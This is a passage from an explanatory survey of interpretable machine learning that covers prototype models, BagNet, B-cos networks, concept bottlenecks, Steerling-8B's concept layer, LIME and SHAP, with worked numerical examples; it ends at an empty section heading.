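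In *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) kept the trained models and changed only the display. They tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a decision tree that branches on whether a photograph contains a given prototype. They traced each similarity score back through the network to the pixels, using methods related to ordinary saliency maps, instead of enlarging the grid. Then they deleted the pixels that each display marked as most important, up to 2% of the image to avoid damaging it too much.

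With ProtoTree's standard display, these deletions left the similarity for matches in test photographs at 95% of its original value on average, so the display was marking pixels that hardly affected it. With the best tracing method, the similarity fell to 65%. For ProtoPNet on cropped birds, the averages were 71% with the standard display and 61% with the best tracing method. The gap may be smaller because the bird fills so much of a cropped photograph that even a poor display usually marks part of it.

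An inaccurate display can also make a good model look biased. According to ProtoTree's standard display, 51.9% of the matches in test photographs were almost entirely on the background. When Xu-Darme and colleagues traced the scores back to the pixels, the figure was 0.5%. Someone who trusted the standard display might have rejected the model, believing that it recognised birds by background features such as branches.

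### How people use the explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 crowdworkers each, 950 people in total. In one task, workers saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible answers for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and tried to choose the correct one. The explanations didn't name the species, so workers couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

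The table shows the results for the bird photographs. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc method that draws a heatmap for an ordinary network. The last column covers only photographs the model classified correctly, and guessing would score 25%.

| Explanation | Believed correct predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Chose the right answer of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
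| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |

Workers believed more than half of the wrong predictions, whichever explanation they saw. Every figure in the last column is better than guessing, so workers could use the explanations to some extent, but the models designed to be interpretable did worse than Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared on photographs that the model had misclassified, where workers chose correctly only 26.4% of the time.

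These studies tested simplified explanations because the full ones had overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Workers saw ProtoPNet's matches without most of the numbers. For ProtoTree, they saw the model's earlier decisions and made only the last two themselves. The results are therefore weaker evidence about experts with time to read everything, but the need to simplify suggests that few people could use the full versions.

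Kim and colleagues also asked workers to rate how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they found no statistically significant relationship, but their p-values suggest that the calculation used only about ten data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Workers still valued explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

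### Prototype models since 2025

Ten prototypes for a species may not provide ten different reasons for a classification. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) describes how prototypes drift towards whichever region best separates the species, until several match the same spot. Earlier models added a penalty for overlap, but the classification objective can outweigh it. The paper instead uses the geometry of the feature space to keep the prototypes apart. This should stop them from duplicating one another, but two prototypes with very different features could still both match what a person would call the head.

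Other recent models leave a large pretrained image network unchanged and build an interpretable component on top. *DisParQ* (2026) learns a shared dictionary of parts without any labels, even class labels. It describes each image with a few dictionary entries and assigns every patch to exactly one of them. Testing the dictionary does require human labels, because the test starts from one part that people have marked, such as a wing, and checks whether the description retrieves the same part from other images. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) also keeps its pretrained network fixed and builds if-then rules for images of the digestive tract. It cites a method that extracts prototypes from a trained classifier without changing its accuracy.

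This avoids retraining, but the prototypes can only be as interpretable as the features they are built from. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), people judged the features of six vision transformers, a common design for image networks. Every foundation model tested had features that were generally harder to interpret than those of an older model of the same size trained on labelled images. The study did not test prototypes, so choosing or combining features well may recover some of the lost interpretability.

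### Adding up evidence from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, avoid the location problem by preventing a cell from depending on distant pixels. Their BagNet is a ResNet-50 altered so that each final feature depends on a patch of only 9×9, 17×17 or 33×33 pixels. The model computes a score for every class from each patch, averages each class's scores over all patches regardless of their position, and turns the averages into probabilities.

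Suppose four patches that don't overlap have scores of 9, 3, 0 and −4 for "tench", a kind of fish. The average is 2. If someone paints over the first patch and its score falls to 1, the average falls by 2, to 0. It would fall by 2 whatever the other patches contained. In the real model the patches overlap, so the effects of two changes are guaranteed to add up only if the changes are far enough apart.

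Each 33 × 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of an ImageNet image at the usual size of 224 × 224. With patches of that size, BagNet's top five answers included the correct class 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.1% for VGG-16, a standard network. With 17 × 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images. BagNet processes 155 images per second, compared with 570 for an ordinary ResNet-50.

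Because the heatmaps are exact, Brendel and Bethge could see what evidence the model used for each class. The patches with the highest scores for "tench" often contained fingers, because people who photograph a tench are usually holding it up. The model also identified book jackets by their lettering, and so confused them with printed T-shirts. It classified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of some sliced cucumber looked like apple skin. Since the model adds up the evidence from each patch, a photograph of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

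A person can follow how BagNet averages the patch scores, but not how it computes the score for each patch. BagNet can show that a patch containing fingers counted as evidence for "tench", but a person has to guess that the fingers, not the green background behind them, produced the score.

An exact explanation can also be hard to read. In one of the HIVE tasks, workers saw BagNet's heatmaps for four species and had to identify the species the model had predicted. The correct answer was always the heatmap with the most evidence. Workers chose it 50.4% of the time when the model's prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong, because the heatmaps for the leading candidates looked very similar.

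### A different matrix for every image

B-cos networks keep the full view of the image that BagNet gives up. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, start from the basic operation of a neural network, in which a unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results. This sum equals the length of w times the length of x times cos θ, where θ is the angle between them. They replace it with:

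- B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

‖x‖ is the length of the input, and the weights always have length 1. The developer chooses the number B. When B is 1, the output is an ordinary weighted sum, and a larger B shrinks the output unless the weights and the input point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and receives an invented input of 2.4 and 0.7. The ordinary weighted sum is 2.0 and the length of the input is 2.5, so cos θ is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. With B = 2, the output is 2.5 × 0.8² = 1.6. An ordinary unit would give the same output if its weights were 0.48 and 0.64, the original weights multiplied by cos θ. The first input value then contributes 0.48 × 2.4 = 1.152 and the second 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448, which add up to 1.6.

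For a particular image, each layer in a network of such units multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x), so the output is exactly W(x) · x. Böhle and colleagues remove every operation that would break this equality, such as batch normalisation. Each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight in W(x). A black pixel has a value of 0 and could never contribute, so they also give the network the inverse of each colour, which is 1 for black.

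Many ordinary networks are also equivalent to a linear calculation for any one image, so exactness isn't the main advantage. But in those networks, the weights of that calculation look like noise to people and do badly in tests of explanations.

B-cos training makes the weights resemble the input. A unit's output can never exceed the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as the input. The training objective rewards large outputs for the correct class, so the weights have to align with patterns common in that class. A larger B shrinks the output of misaligned weights further, which increases the pressure to align. When Böhle and colleagues display the row of W(x) for a class, it looks like a coloured picture of the relevant object.

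The B-cos paper converted four standard designs, including VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, and reports accuracy similar to the originals on ImageNet. It also reports that its contribution maps beat other explanation methods on every design, both in quantitative tests and by eye. The calculation that produces these maps also works for units inside the network, so it could locate the evidence for a prototype. *COMIX* (2025), a newer prototype model, draws on B-cos networks.

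### What an exact sum leaves out

Removing an input from a B-cos network can change the output by a different amount than that input contributed. In the example above, the second input contributed 0.448. Setting it to 0 changes the angle, which lowers the weight on the *first* input from 0.48 to 0.36, and the output drops by 0.736, from 1.6 to 0.864. In an additive model for tabular data, without terms for pairs of features, changing one input would not affect the other inputs' contributions. A B-cos network can be accurate because its weights depend on the whole image, but for the same reason the sum shows only what the weights were, not how the image produced them.

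This matters even more for text, where words often change each other's meaning. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models into B-cos models while training them for a particular task, which is more efficient than earlier B-cos methods. It reports task performance comparable to ordinary training and, in automatic and human evaluations, explanations that were more faithful and easier for people to interpret than post-hoc ones.

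Suppose such a model classifies "not good" as negative, and "good" has a negative contribution. That number may be accurate for this phrase, although "good" would probably have a positive contribution in "good film". The word "not" changed the weight on "good", but the list of contributions only gives the resulting weight. To find out how it changed, a reader would have to follow the calculation through layers whose matrices are as hard to read as those of any other network.

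## Models that reason through concepts nobody labelled by hand

A box around a bird's head shows where the evidence is, but not whether the head's colour, its shape or something else counted. A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as "black wings", tied to a variable inside a model. If the model computes its answer from such variables, readers can see which properties it used. It is hard to make sure that the variable called "black wings" stands for black wings. Human labels are the obvious way to do this, but they are expensive, and several newer designs are meant to work without them.

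### The concept bottleneck and the price of its labels

Most of these designs descend from the one that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network, g, turns the input x into a short list of concept values, and another, f, turns those values into the answer:

- concepts = g(x)
- answer = f(concepts)

There are three ways to train the two networks. In independent training, f learns from the human concept labels and receives g's predictions only after both networks are trained. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts, so a small λ gives priority to the answer.

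Koh and colleagues tested all three on the CUB bird photographs and on 36,369 knee x-rays. Radiologists had graded ten signs of arthritis in the x-rays, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the model had to predict overall severity on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Typical error in severity (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
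| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points. It also lets people correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value and f will recalculate the severity. When the researchers simulated this by replacing two of the ten values with the radiologists' own, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such a correction shows only how the model uses a concept. A model may use swelling to predict arthritis even if swelling doesn't cause it.

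The ten signs for each of 36,369 examples amount to about 364,000 expert judgements. Labelling the birds took almost 3.7 million answers from crowdworkers. Concept labels can reduce the number of training examples needed, since a concept model trained on a quarter of the x-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. But somebody also has to decide which concepts to label. Radiologists have an agreed list of signs for arthritis, but no such list exists for everything a language model might write about.

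### A variable named "sports"

Even with human labels, a concept variable can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable named "sports" that also encodes gender.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that this variable is 0.9 for reports on men's matches and 0.7 for reports on women's matches. A reader would take both values to mean "this is about sport", but the model can also use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". If it scores "he" over "she" as 10 times the variable minus 8, the score is +1 for the men's matches and −1 for the women's. The predictions and the arithmetic are both correct, and lowering the variable by 0.1 lowers the score by 1, as the explanation implies. Yet an auditor who looks for a variable named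 "gender" will find none and may conclude that the model ignores gender.

In Madsen and colleagues' terms, this explanation is causally faithful but not semantically faithful. Causal faithfulness requires that the variable is part of the calculation, that the explanation correctly predicts the effect of changing it, and that the change is of a kind that occurred in training. Semantic faithfulness requires that the name accurately describes what the variable encodes, and that the variables together account for enough of the prediction, with any remainder reported.

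Names can also be misleading in other readable designs. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, an earlier paper by Madsen and colleagues, discusses networks that answer a question by running a short program, such as "find, filter, take the largest number". The program is readable, but each step is a black-box network, and there is little guarantee that the step named "filter" does any filtering.

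Leakage probably occurred in the x-ray experiments. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model with a very small λ, replacing its concept values with the true ones made its predictions slightly worse. Correct information about bone spurs should improve predictions, so f had apparently learned to use values that didn't represent the concepts they were named after. Leakage might also explain part of the joint model's four-point advantage over independent training on the bird data, since joint training lets the model adjust its concepts to suit the task.

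In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace concept variables back to the input and found that the variables corresponded to nothing meaningful in it. This result is worrying but not decisive, because some post-hoc methods do no better than chance at finding the evidence a network uses.

Independent training gives some protection, because f learns from labels of 0 and 1, which can't carry extra information. However, f still receives g's predicted values when the model is in use, and these can be anything in between. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinary training, which requires a variable to predict its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. The paper's "minimal" models therefore also learn to predict the variable from its concept. In the sports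 example, both kinds of report have the label "sports", so the best prediction for either is 0.8 if they are equally common. Training the variable to match that prediction would push 0.9 and 0.7 together and erase the information about gender. This method still needs a reliable concept label for every example.

### Learning concepts by reconstruction

A self-explaining neural network, or SENN, has no concept labels at all. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. They replace the features with learned concepts and let the coefficients vary with the input:

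- score = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the amount of concept i in the input, and θᵢ(x) is its coefficient. Separate neural networks compute the two. Without a further restriction, this would be about as flexible as any deep network and no easier to interpret, because the coefficients could change completely from one input to a nearly identical one. Training therefore adds a stability penalty:

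- penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀ·J(x)‖

∇f(x) gives the rate at which the score changes with each part of the input, and J(x) gives the same rates for each concept. If the coefficients were constant, the two terms in the penalty would be equal and the penalty would be 0.

If a model has one input and one concept, both equal to x, and the concept's coefficient also equals x, then at x = 2 the score is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising x by 0.1 adds 0.41 to the score, rather than the 0.2 a reader would expect from a coefficient of 2, because the coefficient rises as well. The true rate of change at x = 2 is 4 and the coefficient is 2, so the penalty is 2. A model with a constant coefficient of 2 would give the same score at x = 2 with no penalty.

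The concepts come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. The full training objective is:

- task error + λ · stability penalty + ξ · reconstruction error

Another constraint keeps the concepts sparse, so each input uses only a few. The concepts have no names, so to find out what one stands for, the reader looks at the training examples with the highest values for it. For handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in sevens. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the concepts were mostly colours and patterns such as stripes. The model mistook one deer for a ship, apparently because the blue background counted against "deer".

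Accuracy on the digits was 99.11% without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty tested. On CIFAR-10 it was 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par for a model of that size. They also tested the penalty on the COMPAS data, using the original features instead of learned concepts. The explanations for two people who differed only in race were more consistent when training included the penalty. Across several datasets, SENN's explanations were much more stable than those of LIME and other post-hoc methods.

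Faithfulness was tested by setting one coefficient at a time to 0 and checking whether the probability fell in line with the concept's relevance. This avoids damaging the input, but it is an easy test for a model that sums its concepts' contributions, because removing a term always lowers the score by that term's value, whatever the concept means.

The stability measure also has a gap. It divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so it does not limit how much the concepts themselves change. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash exploited this in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) by adding noise to an image of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2, while the model still predicted 9. Across the test set, attacked images typically ended up closer in concept values to an image of another digit than ordinary images are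 to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, which is a lot if pixels run from 0 to 1, but the altered 9 still looked like a 9.

Zheng and colleagues were surprised that the coefficients hardly changed. If a model can still output "9" with the concepts of a 2, it may rely heavily on its coefficients to recognise the digit. The coefficients could easily carry that information, because the network that computes them also receives the whole image. For the photographs, this network is much larger than the one that computes the concepts.

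The additive formula and the penalty therefore give SENN fairly good causal faithfulness, at least for small changes. Semantic faithfulness depends on a reader guessing what each concept means from a few examples, and training for reconstruction does not push the concepts to match the ones an expert would use. Koh and colleagues tried to predict the radiologists' ten signs from the internal values of a SENN trained on the x-rays. The error was 0.68, the same as for an ordinary network, while bottleneck models trained on the labels had errors of about 0.53.

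### Taking the labels from other models

Instead of giving up on names, a developer can get both the names and the labels from models that already exist. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained to match images with text have removed the need for people to label concepts in each image. The most widely used is CLIP, which scores how well a phrase fits a picture. Oikarinen and colleagues published one such label-free bottleneck in 2023. The general recipe is:

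1. A language model lists features that might identify each class, such as "black wings" and "a thick beak" for a crow.
2. An image-text model scores every phrase against every training photograph.
3. These scores take the place of human concept labels.
4. A final layer learns to predict the class from the concept values, using only the task labels.

A developer can build a concept bottleneck for a new set of classes without anyone labelling features such as beaks by hand. Later versions arrange the concepts in a hierarchy. Some need a person to specify it, while *CHOQOLATE* learns it during training.

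If the final layer is a weighted sum, each concept's contribution to the answer is exact, just as in a bottleneck with human labels, but it is less certain that the concept's name describes what its score measures. If a photograph shows a crow from the front with its wings hidden, an image-text model may still give "black wings" a high score, because captions that mention crows often mention black. The variable would then partly mean "looks like a crow". The majority-vote labels for the CUB birds have the same defect, but researchers can check those against the labels for individual photographs. To check machine scores this way, they would first have to collect human labels for a sample.

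### Finding 33,000 concepts for a language model

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs, applies this approach to text on a much larger scale. It learns by filling in masked words, so a prompt with words missing is familiar to it. Madsen and colleagues built its list of concepts before they trained the model:

1. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them about a paragraph long.
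2. A language model tagged each passage with its topics, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.
3. An algorithm grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters. About 17,000 of these were too incoherent to keep.
4. A language model named and described each remaining cluster, and near-duplicates were merged, which left 33,732 concepts.
5. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to passages and then labelled the training text, more than a trillion tokens in all.

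No person wrote the resulting concept labels. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the assigned concepts fitted new passages. They averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived from the original tags. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the model's on the samples that both rated.

The labels apply to whole passages, but the model uses a concept value for each word. Training therefore uses the probability that a concept appears *somewhere* in the passage, which is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that it is absent at each position. This probability is high if the model clearly detects the concept at even one position. If the model gives the concept "football" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at three positions, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84.

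### Splitting every output score

Like any language model of this type, Steerling-8B computes a list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to score every possible output word. Its concept layer splits this hidden state into three parts:

- hidden state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

Each concept has its own list of numbers, or direction, which the model multiplies by the concept's value at that position. The unnamed concepts have no labels. They learn to represent whatever the named ones miss, and there are three of them for every named one, or about 101,000. The residual is whatever remains after subtracting both. The last step of the model is linear, so the score of any output word splits in the same way. Here is an invented example for the word "goal":

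| Part | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|
| Named concept "football" | +2.4 |
| All other named concepts | −0.3 |
| Unnamed concepts | +1.5 |
| Residual | +0.4 |
| **Total** | **4.0** |

This split involves no approximation, but exactness alone proves little. Because the residual is defined as the remainder, the parts would add up even if the concepts were nonsense. What matters is how large the residual is, and Madsen and colleagues measure this with:

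- concept share = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

In the example, the named concepts add up to 2.1 and the unnamed ones to 1.5, so the share is 3.6 / 4.0, or 0.90. For Steerling-8B the average was 0.876. This doesn't mean that people can read 87.6% of a prediction, because the share counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the example, it would still be 0.90 if the named concepts added up to 0.1 and the unnamed ones to 3.5. The developers could have raised the share to 1 by removing the residual, but they kept the residual because the model performed noticeably worse without it.

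Training also includes some protection against leakage. At first, the model predicts words from the annotated concepts instead of its own concept values, much as in independent training. It then relies increasingly on its own values, but during the main training run the developers kept substituting the annotated ones at least half the time, so any extra information hidden in a concept such as "sports" was often missing and therefore less useful. Another penalty discourages the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones, but the overlap rose sharply again in the last third of the main run. The developers attribute this to heavy masking, which left the model little context, and to its growing reliance on its own concept values.

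They also tested whether the concepts control what the model writes. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, they added each concept's direction to the hidden states in the model's earlier layers, then had a language model score the resulting text on two scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
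| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 |

The directions have roughly the effects their names suggest, which is evidence for both kinds of faithfulness. But a plain request in the prompt worked almost as well and produced much better text. The method also failed for roughly a third of the rarer concepts, which never became active however strong the push. The developers attributed this to the lack of such interventions in training, so they added a steering phase to a later stage. Even when the split in the concept layer is exact, it may not predict the effects of a change made earlier in the network.

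### What the constraints cost

To find out whether the concept layer makes a model worse, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, using both Steerling's design and ordinary models that predict the next word, over a roughly thousandfold range of computation. They conclude that the layer makes models slightly worse, by an amount that stays fixed with scale. In both designs, the concept measures improved with more computation, as larger models detected the labelled concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual.

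The trend in lost performance is harder to interpret than this suggests, because the list of concepts stays the same size however small the model is. The concept layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This leaves the smallest models with few parameters for everything else, so part of the improvement with scale comes from the concept layer's shrinking share. The developers acknowledge this and fitted a curve to the small models that allows for it. The curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B at filling in masked words, which was closer to the actual error of 2.72 than the 2.25 predicted by a simpler extrapolation.

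Predictions for the concept measures were mostly close. For example, the predicted share was 0.915 and the observed share was 0.876. The exception was the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which was 1.55, while one formula predicted 2.16 and another 0.62. Whether Steerling-8B did better or worse than expected on this measure therefore depends on the formula.

The developers report average scores on standard benchmarks within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This suggests that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but it doesn't isolate the layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in training data and design. The pairs of smaller models are a fairer comparison. All of these results come from the developers' own tests.

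### Do the names fit?

Language models can invent a plausible name for almost any group of words, so Madsen and colleagues also asked people. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. For example, a word that makes up 1% of those passages and 0.01% of all text is 100 times as common as usual.

Nine people first wrote their own names for 100 concepts from such lists, without seeing the machine's names. Of the lists they rated, they judged 55% to show a recognisable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

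| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Machine | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The machine-generated names were at least as good as those written by people. This is good evidence that the names are meaningful, although the study covered only 34 of the 33,732 concepts. It tested the list of concepts rather than the model, since the word lists came from the labelled text and did not depend on Steerling-8B. The results show that "football" is a good name for a group of passages, but they don't establish what the model's variable called "football" encodes.

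A separate test does use the trained model. For each concept, a language model rates how well the name matches the words whose scores the concept's direction raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Training did not directly reward this match, so the result supports the names. The test would still miss the problem with "sports", because a variable that strongly raises "match" and "goal" would pass even if small differences in its value also revealed gender.

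The penalty on overlap wouldn't reliably catch this either, because it compares the named concepts only with the unnamed ones. A direct check would be to test, across many passages about sport, whether the exact value of the "sports" variable predicts the gender of the people in them. If it does, the name is incomplete, even if the sum is exact. An outside researcher with access to the model's internal values could run this test for any concept and any property that might leak. The test would need human labels for the property, but only on a sample of passages rather than a trillion tokens.

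## Explanations from perturbing the input

The designs described so far only help developers who adopt them before or during training. With a finished model, people can still change the input and see how the output changes. The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one word at a time and measures the change in the model's score. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, delete many combinations of words and summarise the results as one number per word.

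### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A model may be far too complicated to describe as a whole and still behave fairly simply around a single input. LIME therefore fits a surrogate that imitates the model only there. For a text, it works as follows:

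1. LIME makes many copies of the text, for example 5,000, and deletes a random set of words from each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and records the score for the class it is explaining.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It selects the K words that best predict the scores and fits a linear formula to them. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation.

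The formula minimises the weighted error over all the copies:

- error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²
- π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here f(z) is the model's score for copy z, g(z) is the surrogate's estimate, and D is the distance between the copy and the original. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. For photographs, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

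Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are unrelated to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem could not be seen from the accuracy figure, and finding it did not require anyone to mark suspicious words in advance.

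The method can explain a prediction poorly even when it is applied correctly. If a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, no set of patches can express that reason. The model may also be too nonlinear, even close to the input, for a linear formula to approximate it well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the user the result.

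### Settings that change the explanation

The invented "not good" classifier from earlier shows why the kernel width matters. Its positive score is 0.5 with no words, 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.1 for "not good". No linear formula fits all four scores, so the kernel's weights determine where the surrogate makes its errors.

| Weight of full text | Weight with one word missing | Weight of empty text | Coefficient of "not" | Coefficient of "good" |
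|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |

The word "good" counts slightly in favour of a positive label when the kernel is wide, but against a positive label when it is narrow. Each row gives the best possible fit for its weights. In the last row, the surrogate ignores the empty text, and its coefficients equal the leave-one-out scores.

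A 20-word sentence has more than a million possible combinations of kept and removed words, so LIME tests a random sample of them, and a second run may give a different explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME involves several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

A third choice is how to remove a word. A tester can delete it, replace it with a placeholder or substitute another word, and the model may respond differently to each. All three can produce out-of-distribution inputs.

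### Dividing the credit for a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the players are the features, such as the words in a text, and the payoff is the difference between the model's score for the full input and its score when every feature is absent. Starting with no words, the method adds them one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order, and a word's Shapley value is the average change it makes.

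| Order | Effect of adding "not" | Effect of adding "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" first | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| "good" first | −0.80 | +0.40 |
| **Average** | **−0.45** | **+0.05** |

The two averages add up to −0.40, the change from 0.5 for the empty text to 0.1 for "not good". The leave-one-out scores, −0.8 and −0.3, add up to −1.1.

These methods measure different things. Leave-one-out measures a word's effect on the score when all the other words are present. If an editor cuts "good" from this review, the positive score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, which matches the leave-one-out score of −0.3. The Shapley value of +0.05 would mislead her, because it averages two effects with opposite signs. But leave-one-out does badly when evidence is redundant. If either "awful" or "horrendous" is enough for a negative label, leave-one-out gives both words a score of zero, while Shapley values would divide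 the credit equally between them.

With more features, the same average can be written as a sum over subsets:

- φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, S runs over every subset that leaves out feature i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known argument for using these values, under the name SHAP. They consider explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up, and ask for three properties:

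- **Local accuracy:** the numbers and a constant add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same whichever other features are present, its number doesn't fall.

They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. In the example above, LIME with equal weights lacks local accuracy, because its surrogate gives "not good" a score of 0.275, whereas the model gives it 0.1.

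The proof shows which numbers follow from the three properties, but not that everyone who wants an explanation needs those properties. The editor, for instance, has no use for numbers that add up. Dasgupta and colleagues point out one benefit of local accuracy, that two inputs with the same SHAP explanation must get the same prediction. LIME doesn't guarantee this. SHAP's guarantee is weak, though, because −0.4 for "not" and 0 for "good" would also add up correctly.

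### KernelSHAP

Exact Shapley values require the model's score for every subset of features, about a million subsets for 20 words and 10³⁰ for 100. One shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee found another by proving that LIME's own regression produces exact Shapley values if it drops the limit on the number of words and weights each subset as follows:

- π = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

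Here s is the number of features present, and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula divides by zero for the full and the empty input, so their weights are infinite and the surrogate must match the model exactly on both.

With ten features, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a subset of five has a weight of about 0.0014. A text with almost everything deleted therefore counts as much as one with almost everything kept, whereas LIME gives most weight to copies that resemble the original.

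KernelSHAP is exact only if it uses every subset of features. In practice it samples a few hundred or thousand subsets, so its results are estimates, though they tend to be more accurate than those from sampling feature orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found regression much more accurate for two decision trees, one that used ten features and one that used only three of 100.

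### Filling in the missing values

A language model can run on a text with words deleted, but a model that expects a blood-test result can't run without one. The usual solution is to fill the gap with many possible values and average the model's outputs. These values can be limited to those that occur together with the features still present (conditional absence), or drawn from the whole dataset, ignoring what else is known about the patient (marginal absence). Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional absence, but this is hard to compute, so their practical estimates assume that features are independent, which amounts to marginal absence.

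The two can disagree about which features matter. Suppose the two kidney tests from earlier, urea and creatinine, always agree in the data, and a model adds 0.6 to the log-odds of death for high urea but does not use creatinine. If half the patients have high results, the average contribution is 0.3, which leaves 0.3 to explain for a patient with high results.

| Kind of absence | Urea | Creatinine |
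|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +0.30 | 0 |
| Conditional | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Conditional absence gives creatinine half the credit because a high creatinine result implies that urea is high too. This correctly describes the data, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know which tests the model uses. A lender required to list the factors "actually considered" could likewise name one that its model ignores. Marginal absence avoids this by running the model on patients with high creatinine and normal urea. The data contain no such patients, so a more complicated model might produce arbitrary outputs for them.

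### One surrogate for the whole model

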